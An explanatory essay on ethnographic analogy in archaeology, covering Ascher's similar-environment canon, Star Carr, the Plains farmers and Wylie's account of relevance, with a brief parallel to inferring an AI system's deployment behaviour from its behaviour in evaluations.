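# Ethnographic analogy and AI evaluation: when behaviour in tests can stand in for behaviour in deployment

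## What is an ethnographic analogy, and where does the similar-environment condition come from?

An ethnographic analogy is an argument from the behaviour of living or recorded people to the behaviour of people whom nobody can observe any more. Archaeologists rely on it because they can dig up objects but can't observe how people used them. An excavator can measure and date a flint scraper, but to learn who scraped what with it, and why, the excavator usually turns to people who use scrapers now or whose use of them was recorded. Ethnography is the first-hand description of a living people's way of life. Ethnoarchaeology is ethnography that archaeologists carry out for their own purposes, because general ethnographers rarely record what an excavator needs to know, such as how long a pot lasts or where the pieces go once it breaks.

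Ascher (1961), in *Analogy in Archaeological Interpretation*, defined interpretation by analogy as "assaying any belief about non-observed behavior by referral to observed behavior", provided the interpreter thinks the observed behaviour relevant. The definition leaves open the hard question of what would make it relevant. Lyman and O'Brien (2001), in *The Direct Historical Approach, Analogical Reasoning, and Theory in Americanist Archaeology*, name the parts of the argument. The source is the observed case, and the target (archaeologists more often write "subject") is the case the conclusion is about. Source and target visibly resemble each other in some respects, the source has a further property that nobody can see in the target, and the archaeologist infers that the target had it too.

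The British archaeologist Grahame Clark reasoned in this way about Star Carr, a Mesolithic (Middle Stone Age) hunters' site in Yorkshire, and Ascher picked out the passage as an excellent example. Clark wanted to know whether a whole community had lived there or only a specialised group. The finds pointed to plenty of hunting and weapon-making, which he took to be men's work, and to a good deal of skin-working. Among the Eskimo (the name then usual for the Inuit and their Arctic relatives), women did most of the flaying and preparing of skins, although men helped, particularly with the heavy job of scraping caribou hides thin. Clark concluded that women, and so a whole community, had lived at Star Carr. Because the site itself yielded only signs of skin-working, he relied on evidence from Greenland and North America to link that work to women. His conclusion therefore depends on whether those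 Arctic hunters were a suitable source for the analogy, and archaeologists had already had a bad experience with unsuitable ones.

### Sollas and the living "representatives" of the Stone Age

Nineteenth-century evolutionists thought the choice of source was easy. They believed that all societies pass through the same stages of development and that some living peoples had stopped at the early ones, so observing those peoples would show what an early stage was like. In the classic example, *Ancient Hunters and Their Modern Representatives*, the Oxford geologist Sollas (1911) matched the Tasmanians, the Aboriginal Australians, the "Bushmen" (now usually San) of southern Africa and the Eskimo with ages of the Palaeolithic, the Old Stone Age of Europe. For instance, he matched the Eskimo with the Magdalenian reindeer hunters of late Ice Age France, and the San with the earlier Aurignacians.

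Sollas used "representatives" to mean descendants or surviving relatives, not just people who lived in a similar way. According to Wylie (1985), in *The Reaction against Analogy*, he believed that each people in turn had occupied Europe while they were the most advanced on earth, then lost it to a more intelligent race and retreated to the ends of the world, where their descendants lived on without developing further. Sollas wrote that the Tasmanians, isolated on their island, had "preserved almost unchanged the habits and industrial arts" of mid-Palaeolithic Europe.

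Interpretation takes almost no effort for anyone who grants this. Archaeologists generally agreed that the *coup de poing*, a Palaeolithic hand-axe, had no handle. Sollas found it "extremely gratifying" that the Tasmanians did not put a handle on their version either, and that they used it, among other things, to help them climb trees. He explained facts that did not fit almost as easily. Polished stone axes were supposed to be a mark of the Neolithic, the later age of the first farmers, yet the Australians, whom he had placed in the Palaeolithic, made them. According to Ascher, Sollas considered independent invention and borrowing from neighbours, and finally suggested that the Australians had learnt to polish stone through a network of contacts that once stretched to Europe.

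Sollas never considered that the scheme itself might be wrong, and Wylie locates the failure there. He assumed the likeness between past and present peoples that his comparisons were supposed to establish. His evidence for descent was also poor. Sommer (2005), in *Ancient Hunters and Their Modern Representatives*, a historian's study named after Sollas's book, shows that he inferred blood ties from cultural likeness and confused tool industries with biological races. He based his prehistoric races on very few fossil fragments, and in some cases on none.

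Sollas also ranked the living peoples, with Europeans at the top, and based much of the ranking on skull capacity. Sommer relates that when prehistoric Europeans turned out to have had larger brains than the average of any modern nation, Sollas suggested that the skulls might have belonged to exceptional individuals such as chiefs or, more probably, that brain size and intelligence were unrelated. He still went on ranking living races by skull capacity. His theory depended on this hierarchy, which gave the order in which peoples had driven one another out, and it allowed him to present colonial conquest as the latest stage of progress. "Justice belongs to the strong", he wrote. No such hierarchy exists, because every living people has an equally long history and none stopped changing in the Ice Age.

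Some of Sollas's sources were thin even as descriptions of living people. Balfour, in *Stone Implements of the Natives of Tasmania*, criticised the "scant and superficial observations" that officials had made in the early days of contact, and thought that scholars had rated the Tasmanians' achievements far too low. Sollas himself estimated that one book of about three hundred pages held almost all the trustworthy information about them.

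Some contemporaries saw the trouble. A reviewer in 1912, whom Sommer quotes, wondered how far anyone could be justified in "construing comparison into identification". And the French archaeologist Joseph Déchelette had already proposed, in 1908, a different explanation of the likeness between Magdalenian and Eskimo art and tools: the two peoples had lived under similar material conditions, and that was enough. Sollas reported this view and rejected it. North American Indians, San and Australians all had a custom of mutilating the fingers, he replied, and so had the ancient inhabitants of southern France. It was hard to see how an environment could bring about so strange a practice three times over, and he thought a common origin far likelier. (He added that Déchelette had ignored the skeletons.)

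Although the inference to common origin is weak, the objection is partly right. Similar surroundings may well lead people to make similar harpoons, but they are a poor explanation of a rite. Archaeologists who later took up Déchelette's kind of explanation limited it, at least officially, to tools such as harpoons.

### Analogy with and without historical continuity

Archaeologists first reacted to Sollas and his school by avoiding interpretation. Wylie recounts that around 1940 the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn complained that archaeology had sunk into "a good deal of obsessive wallowing in detail". Kluckhohn thought avoiding interpretation was hopeless as well as dull, since even calling a piece of stone archaeological means inferring something about what people did. Archaeologists replaced the old practice with a distinction between two kinds of analogy, based on what connects the source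 to the target.

One kind of analogy rests on a historical continuity that the archaeologist can demonstrate. People hand practices down, so a likeness between ancestor and descendant is probably inherited. In Ascher's example, ancient texts and present-day practice both help archaeologists interpret traces of beer brewing in parts of the Near East. In Europe, the tools, houses and granaries of country people link directly with prehistoric ones. Students of the Old World called this the folk-culture approach. Its counterpart in the Americas was the direct historical approach, in which archaeologists start from a documented people and work back, site by site, into the time before documents. The American archaeologist Gordon Willey called this kind of analogy "specific historical analogy".

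However, Wylie concludes from the archaeology of the American Plains that a people's economy can change abruptly even where descent looks direct and the environment has stayed more or less constant. In the 1930s, excavations by William Duncan Strong and Waldo Wedel showed that settled farmers had lived on the Plains in prehistory. Scholars had widely assumed that people there had always been nomadic hunters, like those Europeans met when they arrived, because they thought the country was too dry for any other way of life.

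The other kind of analogy is used where no continuity has been demonstrated between the past people and a living one. By Ascher's reckoning, this covers more than ninety-five percent of human history and a large proportion of the globe. Willey called this kind "general comparative analogy", and Ascher called it "the new analogy". Because the source has no known tie of descent to the target, archaeologists need some other reason to choose the Eskimo over any other people.

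In a footnote, Ascher mentions and dismisses one more category, analogies to what all human beings share. Every people needs energy and has a language, so archaeologists can safely attribute both to any prehistoric group, but they excavate to learn more specific things, such as how a particular group got its food.

### The rules of Clark, Willey and Childe

Three archaeologists offered criteria for the new analogy in the 1950s, and Ascher quotes all three. In 1953, Clark proposed to "restrict the field of analogy to societies at a common level of subsistence". Within that field, he gave more weight to peoples whose ecological conditions were close to those reconstructed for the prehistoric culture. The same year, Willey looked for cultures on the same general level of technological development, "perhaps existing under similar environmental situations". In 1956, V. Gordon Childe advised that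 a source from the same region or ecological province was likely to give "the most reliable hints".

These are not quite the same rule. Clark uses the way of getting a living as a filter and the environment as a weight. Willey puts technology first and hedges the environment with a "perhaps". Childe's advice, at least in the words Ascher quotes, concerns only place. Ascher boiled the three down to a single line, which he called the canon:

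> "seek analogies in cultures which manipulate similar environments in similar ways"

This is the similar-environment condition. The source and target must have similar surroundings, and their people must deal with those surroundings in similar ways. The condition has no "perhaps", so read literally it is stricter than the advice it summarises. The second requirement matters on the Plains, where nomadic hunters and settled farmers lived on the same land at different times. An archaeologist who matched only the land could have taken the hunters as a guide to the farmers, and this very nearly happened. "Similar" need not mean identical, however. A later version of the rule from 1973, which Lyman and O'Brien quote, asks for the same level of subsistence and for "comparable, although not necessarily identical, environments".

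On Wylie's reading of Clark, the condition rests on the idea that peoples who face similar environmental pressures with similar technical means are especially likely to be alike in other respects too. Clark did not specify which respects, or how many. Lyman and O'Brien are more suspicious. They think talk of "levels" and "stages" still relies on the old belief in a fixed course of development, with no stated theory of why unrelated peoples should converge on the same solutions.

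### How much the condition covers

Ascher's similar-environment condition guides the choice of sources where historical continuity is missing. Where an archaeologist can demonstrate continuity, that is itself a ground for the analogy, and many archaeologists have thought it a better ground than a similar environment. Popular summaries of ethnoarchaeology tend to present the condition too broadly, as a requirement for any analogy between cultures.

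The two grounds for analogy, historical descent and similar environment and economy, mix in practice, which may be how they came to be confused. Clark distrusted folk-culture analogies that rested on descent alone, since peasant life has a history of its own, and he wanted economic similarity to reinforce them. As Wylie points out, this meant that even a historically connected source had to pass something like the test for unconnected ones. Similarity of environment and economy is therefore a useful check on every analogy, though descent can also be a reason for drawing one.

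The new analogy was to begin with how people fed and equipped themselves, because most archaeological remains bear on those subjects. Even there, its advocates promised little. Clark thought it could yield "useful clues to general conditions" but called it "a dangerous guide to the particular manifestations of culture". Childe thought it might only suggest where in the archaeological record to look for an explanation. In Clark's view, comparison with living peoples could prompt the right questions, but only archaeology, together with the natural sciences, could answer them. A source that meets the condition is therefore worth considering, but the evidence for the conclusion still has to come from the target.

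Clark did not always keep within these limits. Wylie notes that he drew conclusions about population, the division of labour and social organisation from the similarity between Star Carr and the northern hunting peoples. His argument about women and skins already goes some way beyond subsistence. Ascher's choice of the Star Carr study as his model of restraint is therefore a little odd.

Other archaeologists drew analogies with no visible restraint. Carleton Coon, an anthropologist excavating at Hotu, found two human thighbones side by side, brown and shiny from handling. He recalled that the ancient Canary Islanders had consecrated their kings by holding such a pair over their heads, and that some peoples of the Sudan used thighbones in their rituals, and he wondered whether the kings of Hotu had taken office in the same way. Ascher complained that a reader could not tell which other explanations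 Coon had considered, or why he had preferred this one. He proposed a procedure of elimination instead. The archaeologist lists the possible sources and removes first those whose economies differ from the target's, then those too distant in space, time and form, and then those in which the relationships between objects fit badly with the relationships at the site. The archaeologist then publishes whatever remains together with its rivals, stating how likely each one is.

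Lyman and O'Brien say Ascher decidedly favoured comparative analogy over historical analogy, which is a stronger position than any he takes in his paper. Ascher reports no general agreement on the new analogy "either in theory or practice" and aims to put it on a firmer footing.

### The same inference in AI evaluation

People who test AI systems make the same kind of inference. A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a typed request, into an output, such as a paragraph or a command to a computer. An evaluation is a test run to learn about the system, and deployment is the system's use for real work. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The same model may answer homework questions in one scaffold and edit a company's files in another. The evaluator observes behaviour in the evaluation (the source) and must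 infer behaviour in deployment (the target), often before deployment has begun.

The parallel between archaeology and AI evaluation is one of form only, and it is imperfect. The model tested is often the same one that is deployed, with identical weights, which is a closer tie than any between a living people and a prehistoric one. Ascher's canon is for analogies without continuity, but evaluators still need a version of it. The Plains had continuity of place, and apparently of descent, yet this misled people about how the earlier inhabitants lived. A model's behaviour likewise depends on more than its weights. It also depends on the scaffold, what users ask of it, and what its actions can affect. Evaluators therefore have to ask whether the test and the deployment are similar environments, whether the system uses them in similar ways, and how anyone could establish that beforehand.

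## Why should similar environments produce similar behaviour, and how far does that reach?

The similar-environment condition depends on the idea that surroundings and technology together limit what people can do. People with stone tools, no crops and a long winter must keep warm and either store food or hunt game that stays through the cold months. Their materials allow only a few ways to do this, so two peoples who live under the same limits will quite often choose the same one, even if they have never met. The argument applies only to behaviour that these limits constrain. A long winter gives people a reason to prepare skins, but no obvious reason to trace descent through mothers rather than fathers.

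The American archaeologist Richard Gould, who worked among Aboriginal people of Australia's Western Desert in the late 1960s, tried to turn the idea into a method.

### Gould's limiting factors

In ecology, a limiting factor is a condition that caps the population an environment can support, such as the supply of water. According to Wylie's close examination of Gould's 1980 book, Gould argued that such factors constrain humans as they do other species, and that they did so in the past as they do now. He remarked that nobody seriously doubts that gravity acted on prehistoric people. The archaeologist works out which factors constrained the people of a site and which kinds of behaviour depended most directly on those factors, then asks what behaviour would have been most sensible for people trying to survive there. The answer serves as a baseline.

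Gould then proposed an "argument by anomaly", in which the archaeologist looks for places where the remains depart from the baseline. He treated a misfit as a finding, whereas in an ordinary analogy it counts against the source. Either the archaeologist has overlooked a constraint or, if every ecological explanation fails, the people's own ideas led them to do something that survival did not require.

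Limits can also rule out a proposed account of the past. Gould (1989), in *Ethnoarchaeology and the Past*, examined Paul Martin's theory that human hunters wiped out Australia's large Ice Age animals soon after they arrived. Martin's account involved mass kills of whole herds. But the animals were marsupials, and Gould pointed out that no living Australian marsupial forms true herds. Even red kangaroos, which gather in "mobs", scatter when chased. He inferred that people had hunted the extinct animals singly or in small groups, and that hunting alone was therefore unlikely to have wiped them out. He also cited a fossil site at Lancefield in Victoria as evidence that people and the large animals had lived in the same area for at least 7,000 years. His inference about herds is good, but his inference about extinction is weaker, because hunters can also exterminate a slow-breeding species by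 killing animals one at a time.

Wylie accepts that limits sometimes settle a question outright, for instance when people can work a certain stone in only one way, but she thinks such cases are rare. In all other cases, Gould treated human behaviour as if it were the adaptive behaviour of an animal species. This is itself an analogy, although he had promised to do without analogies. He also left very few anomalies unexplained. When behaviour served no visible purpose, he suggested that it maintained social ties that would help people through a rare local shortage. That may well be true in the desert, but if an archaeologist can always find some level at which a custom is useful, a departure from the baseline is no longer very informative.

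Gould was more persuasive about how much the word "surroundings" has to cover. Lewis Binford, a leader of the New Archaeology movement, had described Alyawara Aborigines making stone knives in relay, whereas among the Nunamiut of Alaska one person generally made the whole tool. Gould had visited the same Alyawara settlement in 1974. People there drove cars, hunted with rifles and ate tinned food, and he never saw anyone use such a knife around the camp. He suspected that they made the knives for tourist shops or a museum. Between 1966 and 1970 he had seen people share the work in the same way on Western Desert reserves, where they made artefacts for sale, but rarely if ever among people still living in the desert, except during ceremonies. Families who came in from the desert changed how they made tools "literally overnight". An archaeologist who used the reserve as a guide to desert toolmaking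 would go wrong, even though the makers and many of the tools were the same.

### Hawkes's four degrees of difficulty

If limits govern some parts of life more tightly than others, inferences about those parts should be safer. The Oxford archaeologist Christopher Hawkes had argued in a 1953 lecture at Harvard, published the next year, that "the more specifically human are men's activities, the harder they are to infer". He considered the techniques by which people made things easy to infer, their subsistence fairly easy, their social and political organisation harder, and their spiritual life hardest of all.

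Wylie explains the ranking by how much nature limits variation. A flint-knapper has to work with the way flint breaks, but a council of elders faces no physical constraint of that kind. Hawkes likewise wrote that there was "nothing in North American ecology, by itself, to compel either Iroquois institutions" or the Constitution of the United States.

Later archaeologists called the ranking the "ladder of inference", and some of them attacked it. Specialists in later European prehistory objected that they often found it easier to grasp a culture's symbols as a whole than to work up to them from its economy. Evans (1998), in *Historicism, chronology and straw men*, considers this a misreading. Hawkes meant the ranking for periods about which nothing can be learned from written sources, even indirectly. In Europe, those were the Palaeolithic, the Mesolithic and the earliest Neolithic. Evans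 points out that for later periods Hawkes was quite willing to use historical records of ancient Eastern cults to interpret European fertility symbols.

### Star Carr, step by step

Star Carr is Mesolithic, so Hawkes's ranking applies to it, and Clark's conclusions about the site fall under all four of his headings.

Clark's conclusions about technology are the best supported. The encyclopedia entry *Star Carr* lists 191 barbed spear points, flint tips and barbs for arrows, chisel-like burins for working antler, and skin scrapers. Later researchers have studied wear on the stone tools, and Hilts, in *Mesolithic microwear*, describes lakeside communities that butchered animals and processed plants and hides. The claim that people worked skins at Star Carr therefore doesn't depend on the comparison with the Eskimo.

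Clark based his account of subsistence mainly on the biology of red deer. According to Current Archaeology's *Return to Star Carr*, he reasoned that the antler must have come from deer killed between October and April, the only months when they carry it. He concluded that people had camped at the lake in winter while following the migrating herds. The rule about deer is dependable enough to meet Gould's standard, but it only shows when the deer died. People could have kept the antler or brought it with them, so the rule doesn't establish when they stayed at the lake. FutureLearn's *Excavations at Star Carr* includes the winter camp among the interpretations that archaeologists have challenged since the 1970s.

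The social conclusions are where Clark needed the Arctic hunting peoples. His argument about women and skins has four steps:

1. People at Star Carr prepared a great many skins.
2. Among the Eskimo, women do most of this work.
3. Women therefore lived at Star Carr.
4. The site therefore belonged to a whole community and not to a party of hunters.

The environment helps with the first step, because hunters in a cold country need skins and have plenty of them. It does little for the second, because cold weather creates a need to scrape hides but does not determine who scrapes them. Clark's description of the Arctic peoples, which Ascher quotes, includes the exception that the Caribou Eskimo thought it wrong, for magical reasons, for women to prepare the skins of drums. In that case, who did the work depended on a belief. An archaeologist might support the second step by arguing that long hunts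 took the men away and left the hides to those who stayed behind, but that would be a claim about how Mesolithic men spent their time, and it would need its own evidence.

The match between the environments was also fairly loose. The people of Star Carr lived beside a reedy lake, hunted red deer, elk and wild oxen, and had enough timber to build large platforms at the water's edge. The Caribou Eskimo lived on open tundra. Both groups hunted deer in northern country with hard winters. Whether that is similar enough depends on what the archaeologist wants to infer. Wylie thinks Clark should have set out how much living hunters of the far north differ from one another, which another archaeologist, David, did in 1973. Clark could then have attached a margin of error to his conclusions.

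He also estimated that four or five families had used the site over about six years. The estimate depended on his belief that he had dug the whole site, and a better choice of Arctic source would not have corrected that belief. According to Current Archaeology's *Life beside the lake*, Mesolithic activity in fact covered about 19,500 square metres, archaeologists have excavated less than a tenth of that area, and people lived there repeatedly between about 9300 and 8500 BC.

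Finally, there were parts of 21 headdresses made from red-deer antlers still attached to pieces of skull, thinned and pierced for wearing. Clark thought hunters wore them to get close to their prey, but allowed that people might have worn them in rituals or dances. According to the encyclopedia entry, ritual is more probable. The holes fit either use equally well, and knowing the climate does not help to decide between them.

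### "Logically no necessary link"

In 1953, on the same page where he recommended sources from similar environments, Clark admitted that peoples with the same economic limitations, in similar or even identical environments, may show "great diversity of cultural expression". If many ways of life are compatible with the same limits, finding a living people under those limits shows that their way of life was possible for the prehistoric people, but not that it was likely.

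M. A. Smith, a field archaeologist who had worked extensively with Hawkes, took the point much further in a 1955 paper, whose argument Chapman and Wylie set out in *Evidential Reasoning in Archaeology*. Smith accepted an inference only if observation could verify all the evidence and the conclusion added nothing to it. She imagined a perfect excavation of a village in the Trobriand Islands of the western Pacific, whose people the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski had described in great detail. The excavators would recover little of what Malinowski knew and would not even get a very full picture of the farming. Smith wrote that there is "logically no necessary link" between human activities and the remains that survive them, and that to argue from one to the other is "a hopeless task".

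Ascher reports a simpler example from the same paper, in which an excavator finds one house larger than all the others. Living peoples use a single large building for various purposes, so whichever purpose the excavator names, a doubter can name another. Smith recalled that studies of living peoples were once expected to supply the necessary analogies, but she thought they had revealed such an "incredible variety" of codes of behaviour that choosing among them was mere assertion.

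Smith's standard of proof is too strict. It rules out any conclusion that goes beyond the observations already made, which would exclude most of science as well as most of archaeology. Chapman and Wylie add that even the descriptions she thought safe might fail it, because calling an object archaeological is already an interpretation. At Star Carr, for example, Clark believed that people had laid down a platform of brushwood at the edge of the lake. *Resolving the issue of artefact deposition at Star Carr* reports that two later researchers, Price and Chatterton, saw no sign of construction and interpreted the brushwood as a natural accumulation.

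Smith's point about variety holds even without her standard, and Ascher's reply addresses that point. He agreed that no analogy proves its conclusion, but denied that all analogies are therefore equally bad. For the large house, the archaeologist should apply Ascher's procedure of elimination to the known uses of such buildings and publish the most likely use along with its rivals. Ascher gave the same reply to R. H. Thompson, who had concluded that readers could judge an interpretation only by the archaeologist's competence. If the alternatives are published, readers can examine the argument instead of relying on the archaeologist's credentials.

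This answer is sensible, but elimination can only test the candidates somebody has listed. If a prehistoric people lived in a way that no ethnographer has recorded, the best remaining candidate will still be wrong. The ranking may also be wrong if archaeologists misjudge what the environment allows, as they did on the American Plains.

### Farmers on the Plains

Strong and Wedel's excavations in the 1930s are a useful test of the ecological argument because the region's earlier and later inhabitants lived on the same land, and scholars also assumed continuity between them. *Toward a History of Plains Archeology* (Wedel 1981) describes how archaeologists had come to expect only hunters. The Spaniards who reached the grasslands in 1541 met people who lived in tents, followed the bison and used dogs to drag their belongings. Three centuries later, scholars in the eastern United States thought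 of the region as a desert. Henry Schoolcraft, who wrote a six-volume study of the Indians, called it a "broad and forbidding barrier". Until well into the twentieth century, many scholars doubted that anyone had lived there in prehistory.

Earlier evidence had suggested otherwise. Ethnographers knew of villagers who grew maize in the eastern Plains. In about 1867 the geologist Ferdinand Hayden reported old earth lodges and pottery all along the Missouri and in the valleys of several other rivers. During the 1880s Johan Udden, a professor at a Kansas college, dug through refuse heaps that he correctly attributed to people who lived partly by farming.

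Strong arrived in Nebraska in 1929 and organised a statewide survey. Herr (2003), in *Frontier Stories*, describes his method as going "from the known to the unknown". He began with the Pawnee, whom written records describe, and worked back to the cultures just before them. Where there were no documents, he relied on the order of the layers in the ground. He and Wedel found evidence of settled farming, from which Strong concluded in 1935 that environmental limits were "not so drastic as have often been believed".

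Scholars had apparently inferred the environmental limit from the behaviour it was supposed to explain. They saw that recent inhabitants hunted, concluded that the dry country allowed nothing else, and then expected past inhabitants to have been hunters because the country was dry. Ascher's eliminations might not have helped. The recent hunters lived nearest, and only someone who already knew that a site's inhabitants had farmed could have ruled them out on grounds of economy.

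Dryness did limit how people lived, but scholars had drawn the limits in the wrong place. Farther west, in the drier country towards the Rockies, archaeologists have found sites with similar artefacts but no trace of crops, earth lodges or villages, and they still disagree about how these sites relate to the farming settlements. The hunters were real too. Bamforth, in *The Archaeology of the North American Great Plains*, writes that people there hunted stampeding bison herds for at least 12,000 years, "but this is far from all they did".

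The case is also evidence against Smith. Strong thought archaeology could "correct as well as confirm" ideas taken from ethnography, and here it did, because villages leave remains that a nomadic camp does not. Other analogies are much harder to correct. It is hard to think of anything Clark could have dug up at Star Carr that would have shown that men scraped the skins.

### Counting across many cultures

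Comparative ethnology provides another way to find out how far the connection reaches. Researchers take a large sample of recorded cultures, often from all over the world, and test statistically whether one feature tends to occur with another. Peregrine (2004), in *Cross-Cultural Approaches in Archaeology*, collects results of this kind that archaeologists might use. He argues that an association found worldwide probably reflects human behaviour in general, not the custom of one people or a few related ones, and he sees no reason in principle why it should not hold for prehistory too.

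Several of these results concern matters that Hawkes thought hard to infer. Houses with a floor area of 14.5 to 42.7 square metres are associated with a custom of married couples living with the husband's family, and houses of 79.2 to 270.8 square metres with couples living with the wife's. Another result puts residential floor space at about six square metres a person. At that rate the smaller houses would hold two to seven people and the larger ones about 13 to 45, so the larger ones look like homes for several related families. Measuring a floor therefore gives an excavator some evidence about a marriage custom that left no other trace.

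However, these results connect behaviour with houses, and hardly any of Peregrine's results connect it with the natural environment. The clearest exception is Carol and Melvin Ember's 1992 finding that societies whose environment makes the food supply unpredictable go to war frequently. If that holds for prehistory, the environment affects more than toolmaking and diet, and Hawkes's ranking is a rough guide at best. But the finding covers only how often people fight, not whom they fight, how they organise a raid or what they believe about the dead.

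Peregrine's summary also leaves out the numbers an archaeologist would need to rely on these associations at a particular site. It doesn't give sample sizes or the proportion of societies that break each rule, and it includes some associations that nobody has tested statistically. For example, one entry records that "most" peoples who build only circular dwellings are nomadic. An archaeologist who finds only round houses has a reason to expect nomads, but cannot tell from "most" whether to expect one exception in three or one in thirty.

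## Which similarities matter?

Any source resembles its target in some ways and differs from it in others, so an archaeologist has to decide which resemblances count. In the 1985 essay where she criticised Gould, Wylie also set out a way to decide, much of it borrowed from logicians. A dispute about a small stone object illustrates several of her points most clearly.

A stone gorget is a thin plate of ground and polished stone with holes through the middle. The name means something worn at the throat, but Curren (1977) suggested in *Potential Interpretations of “Stone Gorget” Function* that the plates may have been potters' tools. Modern potters shape and smooth wet clay with a hand tool called a rib. Like a gorget, a rib is thin and perforated, with a curved edge that is bevelled or serrated.

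### Positive, negative and neutral analogy

Wylie divides such a comparison into three parts, using terms from the economist John Maynard Keynes and the philosopher Mary Hesse. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share, here the shape, the edges and the holes. The negative analogy consists of the known differences. For example, most gorgets are stone, and potters' ribs never are. The neutral analogy consists of the features not yet known to be shared or different, including how people used gorgets. Someone who argues by analogy claims that a feature in the neutral part belongs in the positive part.

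On this account an analogy includes the differences as well as the likenesses, so an archaeologist who lists only the likenesses has left out half of it. Curren did consider the difference in material. He pointed out that potters make ribs of wood, metal and bone, so the material may not matter much to the job. His argument goes beyond comparing features, because it depends on a view about which features make a rib work.

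### Relevance

The crudest argument by analogy assumes that two things alike in some respects will be alike in others. Unless we limit which others, that assumption would support almost any conclusion, and Sollas's work shows the kind of error that can result. Wylie limits it by requiring the known similarities to be relevant to the inferred ones. She takes her definition from Irving Copi's logic textbook, which says one feature is relevant to another if it has "a causal or determining effect" on it.

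*Smudge Pits and Hide Smoking* (Binford, 1967) gives the example of a Magdalenian scraper with distinctive wear on the end not used for scraping. A scraper collected from Plains Indians, still fixed in its wooden handle, has the same wear in the same place. Rubbing against a handle would produce this wear, so the archaeologist infers that the Magdalenian scraper had a handle too. Binford contrasts this with an abstract design that resembles one whose meaning is known. Unless the two designs belong to a continuous tradition, the meaning of one is a poor guide to that of the other, because a meaning does not require any particular shape.

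In the scraper example, the archaeologist reasons from an effect (the wear) back to its cause (the handle). Copi's wording fits reasoning from cause to effect, as when an archaeologist infers behaviour from an environment. Both kinds of argument need a causal connection, but the first fails if several activities leave the same remains, and the second fails if people can live in the same environment in several ways, as they did on the Plains.

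### From formal to relational analogy

Wylie places analogies on a continuum from formal to relational. In a formal analogy, the archaeologist compares features point by point without knowing what connects them. In a relational analogy, the source and target also share the connections between their features. The strongest relational analogies show that the same causal process produced the features in both.

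If archaeologists fully understood the causes at work in a past society, they could explain its behaviour without the analogy. Wylie doubts that this will often happen. The causes are usually part of what archaeologists want to find out, and a past society may have worked differently from any society on record.

Most arguments lie between the two ends, and Wylie collects several criteria for judging them. An analogy is stronger if the source and target share many features, and if these outweigh the differences. It is also stronger if the known and inferred features occur together in many sources, especially if those sources are otherwise different, and if the conclusion goes only a little beyond the premises.

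Wylie explains these criteria, none of which is explicitly about causes, as indirect evidence of a causal connection. A very close match is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the same process may well have shaped both cases. Varied sources help because a connection that holds across them probably doesn't depend on the features that vary. Curren, for example, found that potters used tools of the same shape regardless of the tools' material or the kind of pottery being made, so the connection between shape and use probably doesn't depend on either. A modest conclusion is safer because each further feature an archaeologist infers may have its own cause, which the target may lack.

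The evidence is still only indirect. Clark's conclusions about Star Carr meet these criteria fairly well, since he cited several northern hunting peoples and found a close fit. But Wylie thinks Clark had "merely an intimation of relevance", because he never tested whether environment and technology caused the social arrangements he inferred.

### Gorgets without pots

Curren's argument is also good by these criteria. He showed that potters choose a rib mainly for its shape, which gives a reason why a rib's shape should be related to its use.

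Starna (1979), in *A Comment on Curren's “Potential Interpretations of ‘Stone Gorget’ Function”*, objected that similarity in shape is a risky guide to how an object was used. Archaeologists call one kind of stone weight a "plummet" and take it for a net sinker or part of a throwing weapon. Starna imagined that a surveyor shown one would probably see a surveyor's plummet made of stone, and that an archaeologist shown a surveyor's brass plummet might equally well see a net sinker.

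A joke of this kind could be made about almost any tool, but Starna also had evidence about gorgets. Wylie reports that Starna checked where archaeologists had found them, and many came from sites that were older than pottery or showed no sign of pottery making, where people had no use for potters' ribs. Wylie considers Curren's hypothesis effectively disproved. Some potter may still have found a gorget useful, but archaeologists can no longer treat the shape as a sign of pottery making.

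*Ethnographic analogy from the Pacific* (Ravn, 2011) describes a similar case from Ravn's own research. A paddle-shaped tool from Denmark, about 6,000 years old, is identical in form to a shovel used in the New Guinea highlands. The Danish tool lay near a sunken canoe, so Ravn concluded that it was a paddle.

### Hill's pueblo rooms

In a study published in 1966, the American archaeologist J. N. Hill looked more closely at the target of his analogy, a prehistoric pueblo (a village of adjoining rooms) in eastern Arizona. Its rooms fell into types that closely resembled those in modern pueblos, where people use different types for living and for storage. Hill thought the similarities so great "that they almost cannot be coincidental". He also had a causal reason to expect a room's form to match its use. People need light, air, space and somewhere to cook in a room where they live and prepare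 food, but storing maize requires none of these.

Hill then predicted what each type of room would contain if people had used it as their modern counterparts use similar rooms, and checked the remains. Many of his predictions were correct. This is better evidence of how the rooms were used than the resemblance he started from, because there was little reason to expect those finds if the rooms had served other purposes.

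One of Hill's predictions clearly failed. He expected pollen and other plant remains to be associated with the areas where he thought people had processed food, but they were not. Wylie counts this failure among the study's most valuable results. She thinks it mattered mainly for a larger assumption that nobody had questioned, that the prehistoric villagers got their food in much the same way as modern pueblo people. Archaeologists could not tell from the failure alone which assumption was wrong, but it gave them a specific question to take back to living communities.

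Hill relied largely on common knowledge about what a kitchen or a storeroom needs, and did not systematically study how people in living communities build and use rooms. Curren, by contrast, studied potters carefully but did not check whether the people who made gorgets had pots.

### Binford's smudge pits

Hill belonged to the New Archaeology, whose followers wanted archaeologists to accept conclusions on the basis of tests rather than analogies. Binford had argued in his 1967 paper that an archaeologist should use an analogy to form a hypothesis, deduce what else should be in the ground if the hypothesis were true, and then look for it. The resemblance that suggested the hypothesis would not count as evidence for it.

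Binford's example came from the Toothsome site in southern Illinois, where excavators had found 15 small pits around the edge of a farmstead. The pits were about 30 centimetres across and 34 deep. They held charred corncobs without kernels, and somebody had deliberately covered them with soil. The cobs had burned with so little air that they must have given off a lot of smoke. Excavators elsewhere had taken such pits for maize stores, postholes or the remains of a ceremony. Binford and his colleagues had first suggested that the smoke kept off mosquitoes, which had plagued the team during the dig.

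Binford then collected 13 accounts of how North American Indians smoked hides. In the eighteenth century, for example, the Natchez of the lower Mississippi dug a narrow hole, filled it with dung, rotten wood and maize ears, and stretched a skin over the smoke. Binford judged the match in form "essentially perfect". Most known cases of smoking hides over corncobs also came from the region where archaeologists had found the pits, and most of the pits were late enough for the practice to have continued into recorded times. He therefore proposed that people had used the pits to smoke hides.

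For Binford this was only the beginning, and he went on to suggest how others could test the idea:

- In the recorded cases women smoked the hides, so the style of the pits should vary along with the style of other things women made, such as pottery.
- People smoked hides in spring and summer, between the main hunting seasons, so the pits should occur almost only in base camps occupied at that time of year.
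- If people also made clothing from the hides in the same place, needles should turn up more often where there are more pits.
- Archaeologists should find out whether any other activity used pits of the same form.

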